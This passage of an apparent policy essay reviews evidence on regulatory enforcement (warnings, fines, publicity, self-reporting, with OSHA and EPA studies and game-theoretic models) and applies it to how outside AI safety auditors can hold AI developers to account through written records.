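The example also assumes that the regulator never forgets. Suppose instead that in each period of hostility there is a probability *q* that the agency loses track of the firm's history, perhaps because the inspector who knew it has left, and becomes lenient again. The firm's loss from detection shrinks from 2δ/(1 − δ) to 2δ/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)), and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *p* − *q*). With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.25, the firm needs a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.67. If the agency is as likely to forget as it is to detect, the threshold reaches 1, and no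 firm that discounts the future at all will comply.

An agency is likely to forget a warning that nobody wrote down. Agencies typically warn a firm the first time and penalise it the second, so somebody has to know about the first. If only one inspector remembers the warning, that inspector's successor will see a clean history and give the firm another first warning. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a rule from the political theorist Robert Goodin, "Forgive but never forget", which an agency can follow only if it still knows about past warnings after the staff who gave them have left.

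Agencies rotate inspectors to prevent capture and corruption, because an official who deals with the same few firms for years has the opportunity and the temptation to go easy on them. But Ayres and Braithwaite point out that long relationships also help cooperation develop. A written file eases this conflict because the agency can move an inspector without losing what the inspector knew.

Firms can also benefit from a written record. One cooperating company in California sent its pollution agency formal letters about its progress with an alternative to the legally required equipment. The agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone. Scholz explains that both sides were taking a risk. The agency couldn't be sure that the company was reporting its figures honestly, and the company had no formal approval to rely on if the agency later demanded the required equipment as well. A stricter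 new official could have made that demand in good faith.

### Letting a third party see the file

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture, which they call tripartism, is to bring in a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group would have all the information available to the regulator, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, elected union safety representatives would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the inspection, and receive the report and any later correspondence. If the inspector let a serious hazard pass without good reason, the representatives could pursue it themselves.

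This makes a private bargain harder to keep quiet, since the firm would have to win over the group as well as the agency. But it only works if there is a report and correspondence to share. If an inspector and a manager settle something in the car park, the union is left out even if it has formal rights.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that a group with its own interests might sell out, or be so combative that it wrecks useful cooperation. They hope that competition from rival groups for the seat will keep its holder honest. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough. That is a fair objection to giving a group the power to prosecute. Giving it access to the file is a more modest step, but in AI even this would run into the confidentiality that Anthropic cited when it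 refused to show a parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report.

### Persuasion as a cover for doing less

The most serious criticism concerns how governments use these ideas. Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *A deadly consensus*, argue that the enforcement methods scholars recommended for British workplaces were easily degraded because they suited a government that already wanted lighter regulation. Their *Transcending the deregulation debate?* (2013), which examines the years from 2000 to 2010, argues that an agency can create momentum towards deregulation when it combines responsive regulation with a policy of concentrating on the highest risks.

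Persuasion is the cheapest part of the enforcement pyramid, so it is the part most likely to survive a budget cut. An agency that has lost the staff to investigate and prosecute can describe what remains as a cooperative approach. If its conversations with firms aren't recorded, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it chose that approach or lacked the staff for anything else.

Enforcement in Britain fell sharply. According to Open University figures, inspections by the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator, fell by 60 percent between 2003/04 and 2013/14. Its prosecutions fell by 35 percent over a period one year longer. Local authorities' preventive safety inspections fell by 96 percent. In 2017, Tombs wrote in *Dangerous Times* that the system's capacity to enforce the law "lacks credibility".

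These figures can't show that a belief in persuasion caused the decline, since a government set on cutting "red tape" might have made the same cuts without that belief. The national regulator's prosecutions fell by less than its inspections, which suggests that it lost more of its ability to inspect than of its willingness to prosecute. In the game, this lowers *p*, the chance of detection. If 60 percent fewer inspections reduced *p* from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, and Scholz's average company would no longer find it worthwhile to comply.

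Defenders of responsive regulation can answer that this isn't what they proposed. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that firms motivated by money would exploit a policy of pure persuasion, and that removing the harshest sanctions from the top of the enforcement pyramid would make persuasion less likely to work at the bottom. Braithwaite later developed "networked escalation" for corporations too powerful for one agency to handle. Under this approach, a weak regulator brings in other organisations as it moves up the pyramid. Braithwaite also cites several studies as evidence that responsive regulation works, including a systematic review of what deters corporate crime.

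The defence works for the theory but only partly answers the criticism. Tombs and Whyte are concerned with how the approach holds up under political pressure. It needs well-funded sanctions at the top but looks much the same from outside without them, so it is easy to weaken. Rechtschaffen (2000) would instead keep deterrence as the foundation of environmental enforcement and add more help with compliance, more flexible penalties and compulsory disclosure. Under either approach, an agency could make a retreat from enforcement easier to notice by publishing how many warnings it gave and how many it followed up.

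### Which assumptions hold for an AI auditor?

Auditors may be strongest at detection, because a few evaluators inside one company can look far more closely than an inspector responsible for 1,515 sites. This advantage is limited to what they can access, so *p* might be high for monitoring logs they can search and close to zero for a decision that managers discussed in messages they can't read.

An inspector who overlooks a technical breach of the rules is choosing not to use a legal power, which gives the manager reason to be grateful. When an AI safety auditor finds a hazard, there is often no rule to cite. The auditor then has no citation to withhold in return for cooperation, and can only offer to stay silent about the hazard or delay disclosing it.

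The biggest difference is that a factory can't dismiss its inspector. A developer that dislikes a critical report can decline to renew the arrangement and carry on with no auditor or a friendlier one. Suppose the developer then gets 2 per period, compared with 1 for a firm under a hostile regulator. The auditor's hostility now reduces the developer's payoff by 1 per period instead of 2, and the patience thresholds for cooperation rise from 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8 to 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89. If the developer still gets 3 after losing the auditor, no amount of patience will make cooperation worthwhile.

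A break with an auditor hurts a developer mainly when customers, legislators or the developer's own staff notice that the auditor has left or complained, and care about it. OpenAI publicly promised outside access, so a walkout by one of its evaluators would probably embarrass it. A smaller developer that had promised nothing could lose its auditor without anybody asking why.

Auditors can sometimes escalate a dispute, as Transluce can at OpenAI, but only to more senior people. If none of them acts, the auditor can only publish or leave. Leaving has the weakness that Ayres and Braithwaite saw in the power to shut down a television station, and the auditor also loses its access. Bluffing wouldn't help much, since the developer can check the contract to see what the auditor is able to do.

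Fear of losing access may also change what the auditor wants. In one of Scholz's examples, a regulator removes 25 more tons of pollution a year by being strict than by being lenient, whether or not the firm complies. If leniency brings political support that the regulator values at least as much as removing 26 tons, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade the rules. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture. The prospect of another contract could have the same effect on an auditor.

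An auditor could use a regulator's power to back up its private warnings, much as Braithwaite suggests for weak agencies. A developer that ignores a warning would then risk an investigation by a body it can't dismiss. The auditor would need permission to pass the concern on and a dated record of what it told the developer and what the developer promised, because a regulator can do little with one evaluator's recollection of a conversation.

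## Do warnings without penalties make workplaces safer?

OSHA has kept data on its inspections since the early 1970s, so researchers can compare injuries after inspections that led to a fine with injuries after inspections that didn't. They have mostly found fewer injuries after a fine and no clear change without one. This is only limited evidence against relying on warnings, because an OSHA inspector who leaves without proposing a fine has usually found nothing serious to warn anyone about.

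### What an OSHA inspector can do

When an OSHA inspector finds a breach with no direct effect on safety, the inspector tells the employer and notes it in the case file. OSHA calls this a de minimis condition and does not issue a citation for it. If there is a real danger but OSHA can't show that a rule covers it, the agency may send a hazard alert letter, which recommends a remedy but doesn't order one. Both responses leave a record, but neither carries a penalty. The letter is probably OSHA's closest equivalent to an AI auditor's finding about a hazard that breaks no rule.

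For other breaches, OSHA normally issues a citation, a legal document that describes the breach and sets a deadline for correcting it. Under its *Field Operations Manual*, OSHA proposes no penalty for a less serious breach if the amount would fall below a set minimum. For a serious breach, the starting amount depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone and how likely that is. OSHA then takes off a percentage for small employers, good faith and a clean history. It still proposes a penalty if the employer fixes the hazard on the spot, although doing so can lower the amount.

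The U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, made these reductions more generous in July 2025. Its deputy secretary, Keith Sonderling, argued that small employers working in good faith should not face the same penalties as large ones with abundant resources. According to Jenner & Block's *Recent OSHA Activity Provides Additional Mitigation Opportunities to Employers* (2025), a 70 percent reduction once limited to employers with up to 10 employees now covers those with up to 25. To earn a 15 percent "quick fix" reduction, employers used to have to make the repair during the inspection or on the same day. They now generally have five days, or up to fifteen if they can justify the delay. Both changes were still in the manual in February 2026.

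OSHA applies the reductions one after another. Suppose it has never inspected a certain employer, which has 20 employees and a sound written safety system. If this employer quickly fixes a hazard of moderate gravity, it can end up paying

0.30 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.153,

or about 15 percent of the starting amount, unless that is below the minimum.

The quick fix is a formal version of the deal in the invented example, where a manager promised to close a monitoring gap within two weeks. OSHA would want photographs or other proof by the deadline, and it would give no credit for a partial repair. The citation would also stand, so OSHA could multiply the penalty if the employer repeated the breach. For employers with more than 250 employees, the multiplier is five for the first repeat and ten for the second. An employer that never fixes the original hazard can face a further penalty for each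 day of delay, normally capped at 30 times the daily amount. OSHA can only use these powers if it has already cited the employer, so an informal warning from an inspector wouldn't be enough.

After a citation, the employer has 15 working days to contest it and can ask to meet the head of the local OSHA office. This meeting often leads to an informal settlement. OSHA might lower the penalty, reclassify the breach as less serious or allow more time to fix the hazard. In return, the employer agrees to fix it and gives up its right to contest the citation. Reclassification can be worth more than a lower penalty, because the employer may then still qualify for the clean-history reduction at its next inspection.

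OSHA does much of its bargaining after it has written down a finding, whereas an AI auditor who agrees to leave a concern off the record bargains before anything is written down.

### Injuries after a fine

*Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. OSHA tends to inspect dangerous plants, so comparing injury levels would make inspections look harmful. The study therefore measured the yearly percentage change in each plant's injuries and adjusted for the possibility that OSHA chose plants that were already getting worse.

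*The declining effects of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injuries, 1979-1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) reused some of this data and added two later periods. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) linked inspections in Pennsylvania to workers' compensation claims at manufacturing firms with a single site and more than ten employees.

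| Study | Period | After an inspection with a penalty | After an inspection without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Scholz | 1979–85 | 22% fewer injuries over the next few years | No apparent effect |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1979–85 | 19% fewer | No significant effect |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1987–91 | 11% fewer | No significant effect |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1992–98 | 1% fewer, not statistically significant | No significant effect |
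| Haviland and colleagues | 1998–2005 | 19–24% fewer a year for two years | No effect found |

The results for inspections without penalties in the first four rows come from working papers that preceded the published articles. The first row uses *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, and the next three use Gray and Mendeloff (2002), *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*. The estimates for 1979–85 vary with the statistical model. In the 2002 paper's basic model the fall was 15 percent, and adjusting for plants that were already getting worse raised it to 22 percent.

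These are effects on the plants that OSHA fined. In their working paper, Gray and Scholz estimated that OSHA enforcement reduced injuries by only about 2 percent across the whole sample of large plants.

Nobody has fully explained why fines seemed to stop working in the 1990s. Gray and Mendeloff checked whether the later sample contained more large plants, where inspections have less effect, but the effect had shrunk in nearly every group they examined. How firms classify injuries may be part of the explanation. Even in 1979–85, fines had reduced injuries that kept people off work but not those that put people on lighter duties. By 1996, the second kind made up about half of the total. This could account for over a third of the decline in the fines' effect, but it doesn't explain why fines failed to prevent those injuries. Some firms may have responded to a fine partly by giving injured workers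 lighter duties instead of time off.

The effect reappeared in Pennsylvania, but I wouldn't read too much into that. Gray and Mendeloff had found larger effects in smaller and non-union plants, and Haviland's team studied only single-site firms, which would tend to be smaller. Within that group, they found no effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 employees or more than 250. The larger discounts that OSHA introduced in 2025 go mostly to firms with 11 to 25 employees, so they may do little harm to safety at the firms that receive them. That leaves open whether they weaken the deterrent for other firms.

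### How strong do reviewers think this evidence is?

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, screened nearly 12,000 publications and kept 43. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. IWH, the research institute behind the review, called that evidence of no effect "strong" in its press release, *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*.

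Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues were much more cautious in their Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but that the effect of fines is uncertain, and they rated the evidence as low to very low in quality. They also found no usable studies of warnings, prosecutions or closures, so warnings, the enforcement tool most relevant here, had hardly been studied.

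The newest review of labour inspections, by Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), again leans towards penalties. They pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones, although the studies disagreed so much that the average means little. They found that inspections worked better when they ended in an order, and that high penalties improved safety where low ones didn't. But they warn against generalising from this, because orders and fines may be necessary only for firms that ignore the letter they get after an inspection. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of persuasion would predict roughly that.

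### Why the fine may get too much credit

In the data from 1979–85, Gray and Mendeloff put the overlap between inspections that imposed a penalty and inspections that found a serious violation at 95 to 99 percent. An "inspection without a penalty" is therefore usually one that found nothing serious.

Suppose inspectors visit 200 plants. Half have a serious hazard that causes a fifth of their injuries, and the other half don't. The inspectors fine every plant with the hazard, and all of those plants fix it. Injuries fall by 20 percent at the fined plants and don't change at the others. A researcher would get the same result even if every fined plant would have made the repair after receiving only a polite letter.

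Many of the early inspections were also only checks of records. For most of the early 1980s, inspectors on routine visits started with the plant's injury records and left without looking at the machines if its injury rate was below the average for manufacturing. Visits that ended this way never led to a penalty and probably didn't prevent many injuries.

Records checks can't be the whole explanation, since inspections without penalties had no significant effect in the 1990s either, when OSHA no longer worked this way. But there is some reason to think the checks distorted the early results. OSHA didn't use them for inspections that followed a worker's complaint, and the penalty seems to have mattered less in those inspections. In 1979–85, injuries fell by an average of 4.3 percent a year after complaint inspections with a penalty and by 3.3 percent after all complaint inspections. For routine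 inspections, the figures were 4.3 and 1.6 percent. However, the difference between the two types of inspection was not statistically significant, and the 3.3 and 1.6 percent figures include inspections that ended in a penalty.

Chance can also make enforcement look more effective than it is. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that a workplace's injuries usually fall again soon after a big spike. If the spike attracts an inspector, the inspection will appear to have caused the recovery. Gray and his co-authors tested for this and found that it barely changed their estimates.

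None of these studies had inspectors randomly fine some employers and only warn others for equally serious hazards, which would be a better test of warnings.

### Random inspections

Levine, with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, came closer to an experiment. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. The inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries a year, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales. They used compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

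The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later used a true lottery, with 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme for the most hazardous sites. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the workplaces that OSHA drew had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA left a fifth of the workplaces it drew uninspected and inspected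 about a quarter of those it did not draw. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection under this programme led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years.

Random selection gives good evidence that inspections work, but not that fines do, because the inspector decides whether to propose a fine after seeing the site. An average fall in injuries of 9 percent is compatible with the earlier studies. If half the inspections led to a fine and a 19 percent fall in injuries, and the other half had no effect, the average fall would be 9.5 percent. But the average would be the same if every inspection reduced injuries by 9.5 percent, with or without a fine.

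Scholz found some support for a gentler approach in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (1991). He used state-level OSHA data to test the argument of his enforcement game, and concluded that enforcement reduced injuries more where it was more cooperative. This finding and his work with Gray address different questions, although they seem to conflict. The cooperative inspectors could still issue citations and fines, so Scholz's result supports using penalties selectively, not doing without them.

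### Attention may matter more than money

The financial cost of OSHA's fines is often too small to explain their apparent effect. Foley, a researcher quoted in *The evidence is in*, called the effect of enforcement "surprisingly strong" when the average penalty was about $500 or $600.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, looked for an explanation by comparing the kinds of injury that fines prevented. If employers corrected only the violations in the citation, only injuries related to those violations should fall. If they complied more with OSHA's rules in general, all injuries that the rules cover should fall. In manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers, from 1992 to 1998, the largest reduction was in injuries from exertion, such as lifting, for which OSHA has no standards. Fines seem to have made managers more attentive to safety in general. Citations for missing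 protective equipment were a partial exception, since they also prevented the injuries that such equipment guards against.

This is more encouraging for AI auditors than the simple comparison between fines and no fines, because a written finding sent to a board committee may well get a manager's attention too. An off-the-record remark to the manager probably won't get anyone else's attention.

### What a press release adds

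In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces with large penalties, generally those above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. Workplaces with penalties just below and just above the cutoff have probably behaved much alike, and they pay about the same amount. If other employers nearby behave better after a penalty just above the cutoff than after one just below it, the press release is the likely reason.

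Johnson found that a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries at other workplaces fell too. OSHA would have needed another 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

This is strong evidence because the cutoff removes most of the selection problems that affect the studies of fines. It's also evidence about publicity in particular, because on both sides of the cutoff OSHA had recorded a finding and proposed a substantial penalty, and anyone could look up the case in its online database. Neighbouring employers responded far more when OSHA announced the case. A finding that outsiders could look up may therefore do little for general deterrence unless someone draws attention to it.

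The result also complicates a claim by IWH's president, Cam Mustard, in the institute's press release that penalties at a firm's own site do much more than the mere possibility of an inspection. He may be right when firms hear little about what happens to others. Even sites within one company don't always learn from each other, and Schubert and colleagues cite an American study in which inspecting one site did not necessarily improve safety at the company's other sites.

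Johnson's estimate applies to cases near the cutoff, all of which involved a large penalty, so it measures the added effect of publicizing a fine. An auditor who publicly reports a problem imposes no fine, so other developers might take the report less seriously.

### Confidential help, with conditions

OSHA also funds the On-Site Consultation Program, which offers small and medium-sized businesses a free, confidential visit from a consultant who looks for hazards. State agencies and universities run the program separately from enforcement. The consultants don't issue citations or propose penalties, and they don't normally tell OSHA's inspectors which employers asked for help or what hazards they found.

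In return, the employer must agree to correct every serious hazard by a set date. If it doesn't correct them, the consultant can refer the case to OSHA's enforcement staff, and the employer loses its protection. If people are in immediate danger, the employer must act at once. The consultant sends the employer a written report, and the employer must post a list of the serious hazards and their deadlines where workers can see it.

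A consultant's findings are private. Inspectors don't normally see them, though the employer's workers see some of them. American accounting regulators use a related arrangement, keeping some criticisms of an audit firm secret only if the firm fixes the problem in time.

An AI auditor could put most of these terms into a contract. The referral is harder to copy because it requires an agency with the power to act on an unrepaired hazard even if the hazard breaks no law.

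There is much less evidence about consultation than about inspections. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003) studied both in Washington State and found that compensation claims fell after enforcement inspections, but saw no clear effect from consultation visits. Other research suggests that advice works best alongside enforcement. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which inspections combined with consultation visits seemed to reduce deaths more than inspections alone, while higher average penalties made no such difference. In two further studies, managers were more likely to adopt safety measures if a consultation session followed the inspection.

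The programme is difficult to evaluate because employers volunteer for it. Levine pointed out this problem in another voluntary OSHA scheme, whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. Members must have a low injury rate to join, so the comparison doesn't show whether membership helps. Employers who invite a consultant don't have to meet that condition, but they are probably more willing than most to spend money on safety. They have also agreed in advance to fix any serious hazards the consultant finds, and employers who would rather not know about their hazards don't have to request a visit.

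## What do warnings, fines and self-reports achieve in environmental enforcement?

Apart from Johnson's work on press releases, the OSHA studies examined how a fine affected the workplace that paid it. Research on pollution provides more evidence on how one firm's fine affects neighbouring firms, and on whether firms will report their own breaches in return for a lower penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also defines a warning more precisely than most regulators do, and its definition covers only written warnings.

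### What EPA counts as informal

*New Definitions for Key Terms and Action Categories* (Kelley, Werner and Caballero, 2024) sorts EPA's responses to a suspected violation into three categories. An informal action, such as a warning letter, must be in writing. It gives the legal and factual basis for the concern, asks the firm to correct the problem, recommends a deadline and describes what EPA may do next. A firm that ignores an informal action commits no new offence. A formal action lets EPA impose a penalty or an order, or ask a court for one. A phone call or a remark during an inspection is classed as an "other action".

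Kelley and colleagues explain that clear written communication helps a firm return to compliance and lets the agency document the firm's history. An inspector may raise a problem orally first, but the oral warning counts as an informal action only if a letter follows.

| EPA category | Typical example | Must be in writing? | Can lead directly to a penalty or order? | Appears in the public database? |
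|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other action | Phone call, remark during an inspection | No | No | Not if it was only oral |
| Informal action | Warning letter | Yes | No | Usually |
| Formal action | Penalty order, lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The last column follows EPA's *Informal and Formal Actions* (2010), which explains how the agency's public database, Enforcement and Compliance History Online, displays enforcement. The database had counted phone calls and oral warnings as informal actions in some programmes until EPA reprogrammed it in 2010 to exclude them. A typical warning letter is therefore a published finding without a penalty, but Johnson's results suggest that few other firms will notice it.

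The written date also starts the period for compliance. Under the hazardous-waste rules that EPA summarised, a facility with a lesser violation had to comply within 240 days of the violation's discovery. If it missed that deadline, the regulator could reclassify it as a significant violator and escalate to formal enforcement. In the invented AI example, an evaluator who wrote down the monitoring gap, the promised fix and the two-week deadline would have most of what EPA puts in a warning letter, but could not add the sentence about what the agency may do next.

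### "Compliance first"

The EPA's current policy leans towards informal handling. In December 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of its enforcement office, told staff to ask first how a firm could comply as quickly and efficiently as possible. *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025) states that formal enforcement may be necessary where help or informal action doesn't apply or can't bring rapid compliance. Staff may go straight to formal enforcement in an emergency that threatens significant harm, when a firm withholds records or bars inspectors, or when violations are serious, blatant, or knowing and repeated.

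Pritzlaff's argument resembles Bardach and Kagan's. Demands that go beyond the law prolong negotiations, and long investigations can let a violation continue while the evidence becomes outdated. A firm that knows what EPA expects can start repairs early instead of fighting over procedure.

But Pritzlaff also gave firms new ways to slow a case down. If a firm questions how EPA has applied a rule, staff must refer the question upwards, and the decision on how to proceed must be made at national level. One EPA employee quoted in Bogardus's *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?* (2025) said the memo would "stop all meaningful cases in their tracks", but lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (2025) said the result would depend on how EPA put the policy into practice. By September 2026, *The Trump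 EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) was describing a retreat from enforcement.

The memo could lead to fewer records, although it does not tell staff to stop writing things down and it cites the 2024 definitions as current. Pritzlaff promised a single guide to which violations call for formal action, informal action or a "field warning". EPA classes a field warning as an "other action", so a violation that moves into that group might never reach the public database. The exception for repeated violations would then be harder to use.

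Helping firms can also displace inspections. In *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, Stafford found that the smallest producers of hazardous waste seemed less likely to be inspected in states that ran their own assistance programmes. Federal assistance did not appear to have that effect on state enforcement.

Outsiders can only follow such changes through the records. In October 2026, a new source of these records was Eyes on Environmental Enforcement, a site created by groups including Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative. *Eyes on Environmental Enforcement Provides Online Access to EPA Enforcement Records* (Bergeson, 2026) described the site for the law firm's clients. Such a site can't show conversations that were never recorded.

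### How one fine affects a whole state

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. They counted 423 violations, 2,132 inspections and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

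In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Nearly all of this drop was common to every mill. The fined mill seemed to improve slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second year the estimated reduction was only 27 percent and could have been due to chance.

Suppose a state has 20 mills, each with a 2 percent chance of a violation in any month, so the state can expect 4.8 violations a year. If fining one mill cuts violations by two-thirds at every mill, it prevents 3.2 violations a year. Only 0.16 of those would have happened at the fined mill, so a study of fined mills alone would miss 95 percent of the benefit.

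Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. A mill's managers don't know how willing the regulator is to impose a fine, so they judge by what happens to other mills. If the regulator lets several violations pass, they conclude that they can probably get away with one too. They change their minds if they hear that the regulator has fined another mill.

Regulators did not issue fines at random, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. A regulator that has just fined one mill may also be telephoning others, and the data don't include those calls. Mills might also respond to a neighbour's fine by hiding violations instead of preventing them. The researchers looked for this in reports from months when an inspector was present and found no sign of it.

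The study also covers 44 actions without a fine and found no effect from them on the mill concerned or its neighbours. EPA's data labelled all of these actions formal. They were mostly administrative orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders, and included no warning letters or phone calls, so the result doesn't show whether such warnings work. With so few cases, the study could also have missed a modest effect. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions.

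The result is still a reason to doubt that a written finding changes behaviour by itself. Some of these mills received a written legal order, which is stronger than anything an AI auditor can issue, and neighbouring mills showed no detectable reaction. Anthropic's correspondence with a parliamentary committee suggests that AI developers may care more than paper mills do about how they are described in public documents, but nobody has measured this.

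The finding about fines fits the wider literature. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and concluded that monitoring and enforcement deter violations both at the firm concerned and at others, and that enforcement also significantly reduces emissions. The drop in emissions matters because a firm can improve its violation record by moving from just above a legal limit to just below it, with almost no benefit to the river.

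### Harrington's puzzle

The paper mills received about one fine for every 18 violations, yet only about 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month. Economists had already noticed this puzzling pattern. *Regulatory dealing* notes that EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees and imposes penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying, but firms comply much of the time anyway.

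Winston Harrington proposed an answer in 1988. In his model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group, which it seldom inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm caught violating the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and has a chance of moving back if an inspection finds it complying. Firms in the strict group therefore have reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to escape the extra scrutiny.

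Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Complying costs a firm 200 per period. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 20 percent and the fine is 50, so the average fine per violation is 10. In the strict group, the chance is 50 percent and the fine is 300, so the average is 150. Both averages are below 200, so a firm that thought only about the current period would violate in either group.

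Suppose, though, that a firm found complying in the strict group has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient one, and that its discount factor is 0.9. Let *L* and *S* be its total expected costs, starting from the lenient and strict groups, if it violates when lenient and complies when strict. Then

*L* = 10 + 0.9(0.2*S* + 0.8*L*)

*S* = 200 + 0.9(0.45*L* + 0.55*S*),

where 0.45 is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance of returning after it. The solution is about 599 for *L* and 877 for *S*. A firm that never complies stays in the strict group and pays an average of 150 per period, which adds up to 150/(1 − 0.9) = 1,500. So it complies in the strict group, even though the fine alone wouldn't make it do so.

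The chance of forgiveness has to be high enough to make compliance worthwhile. If the firm has only a 10 percent chance of returning after a good inspection, its expected cost from complying in the strict group rises to about 1,737, and it does better to keep violating and pay the fines. Scholz drew the same lesson about permanent blacklists.

With these figures, the firm spends about 31 percent of its time in the strict group and complies only then. It cheats again as soon as it returns to the lenient group, so a regulator can't treat membership of that group as proof of good behaviour. Firms with lower costs would always comply, and firms with higher costs never would.

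The scheme also depends entirely on records, because the regulator has to know which group each firm is in. Suppose inspectors give half the violators in the lenient group only a verbal warning and don't record the violation. The chance of moving to the strict group falls from 20 to 10 percent per period, and the example firm's time in compliance drops from 31 to 18 percent. If inspectors record nothing, every firm stays in the lenient group and the example firm never complies.

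In the laboratory, 114 students played firms. With the figures above and a 90 percent chance of return, they complied 11 percent of the time in the lenient group and 63 percent in the strict one. The theory predicts 0 and 100 percent. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap between the results and the predictions to people usually, but not always, choosing the more profitable option. They also cite two field studies that fit the theory. American paper mills caught violating were inspected more often for three to six months, and inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly deterred later violations.

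Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result need not hold if firms differ or the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them. *Regulatory dealing* suggests another explanation, that the regulator may tolerate some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. That is closer to the bargain between an evaluator and a manager, and neither side would need to write it down. Shimshack and Ward's reputation effect could also explain part of the puzzle, since a rare fine that every mill hears about deters more than its amount suggests.

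### A lower penalty for firms that report themselves

Many regulators offer a reduced penalty to a firm that reports its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence. If a regulator catches violators with probability *p* and fines them *s*, a violator expects to pay *ps*. The regulator can offer anyone who confesses a fixed fine of *ps*, or slightly less. Violating costs about the same as before, so the same firms will do it, but now they report it.

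In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 100 illegally release pollutants. The regulator inspects one firm in five, at a cost of $2,000 per inspection, and fines each violator it finds $50,000. The expected fine per violator is therefore $10,000.

| | No self-reporting | $10,000 fine for self-reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a violation to the firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Firms examined | 200 | 180 |
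| Cost of examinations | $400,000 | $360,000 |
| Total fines | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Violations the regulator knows about | 20 | 100 |

The regulator saves $40,000 because it no longer examines firms that have confessed. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a large one. The last row may matter more for safety than either benefit, since a regulator can only require firms to fix the hazards it knows about.

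The discount has to match the chance of detection. If budget cuts reduced examinations from one firm in five to one in twenty, a violator who stayed silent would expect to pay only $2,500, and nobody would volunteer to pay $10,000. The regulator could lower the fine for self-reported violations to $2,500, but then more firms would commit violations. Cutting inspections therefore undermines a policy of encouraging self-reporting. The model also assumes that firms know about their own violations. In practice, a firm often has to look for them, and it may prefer not to if finding one leads to a fine.

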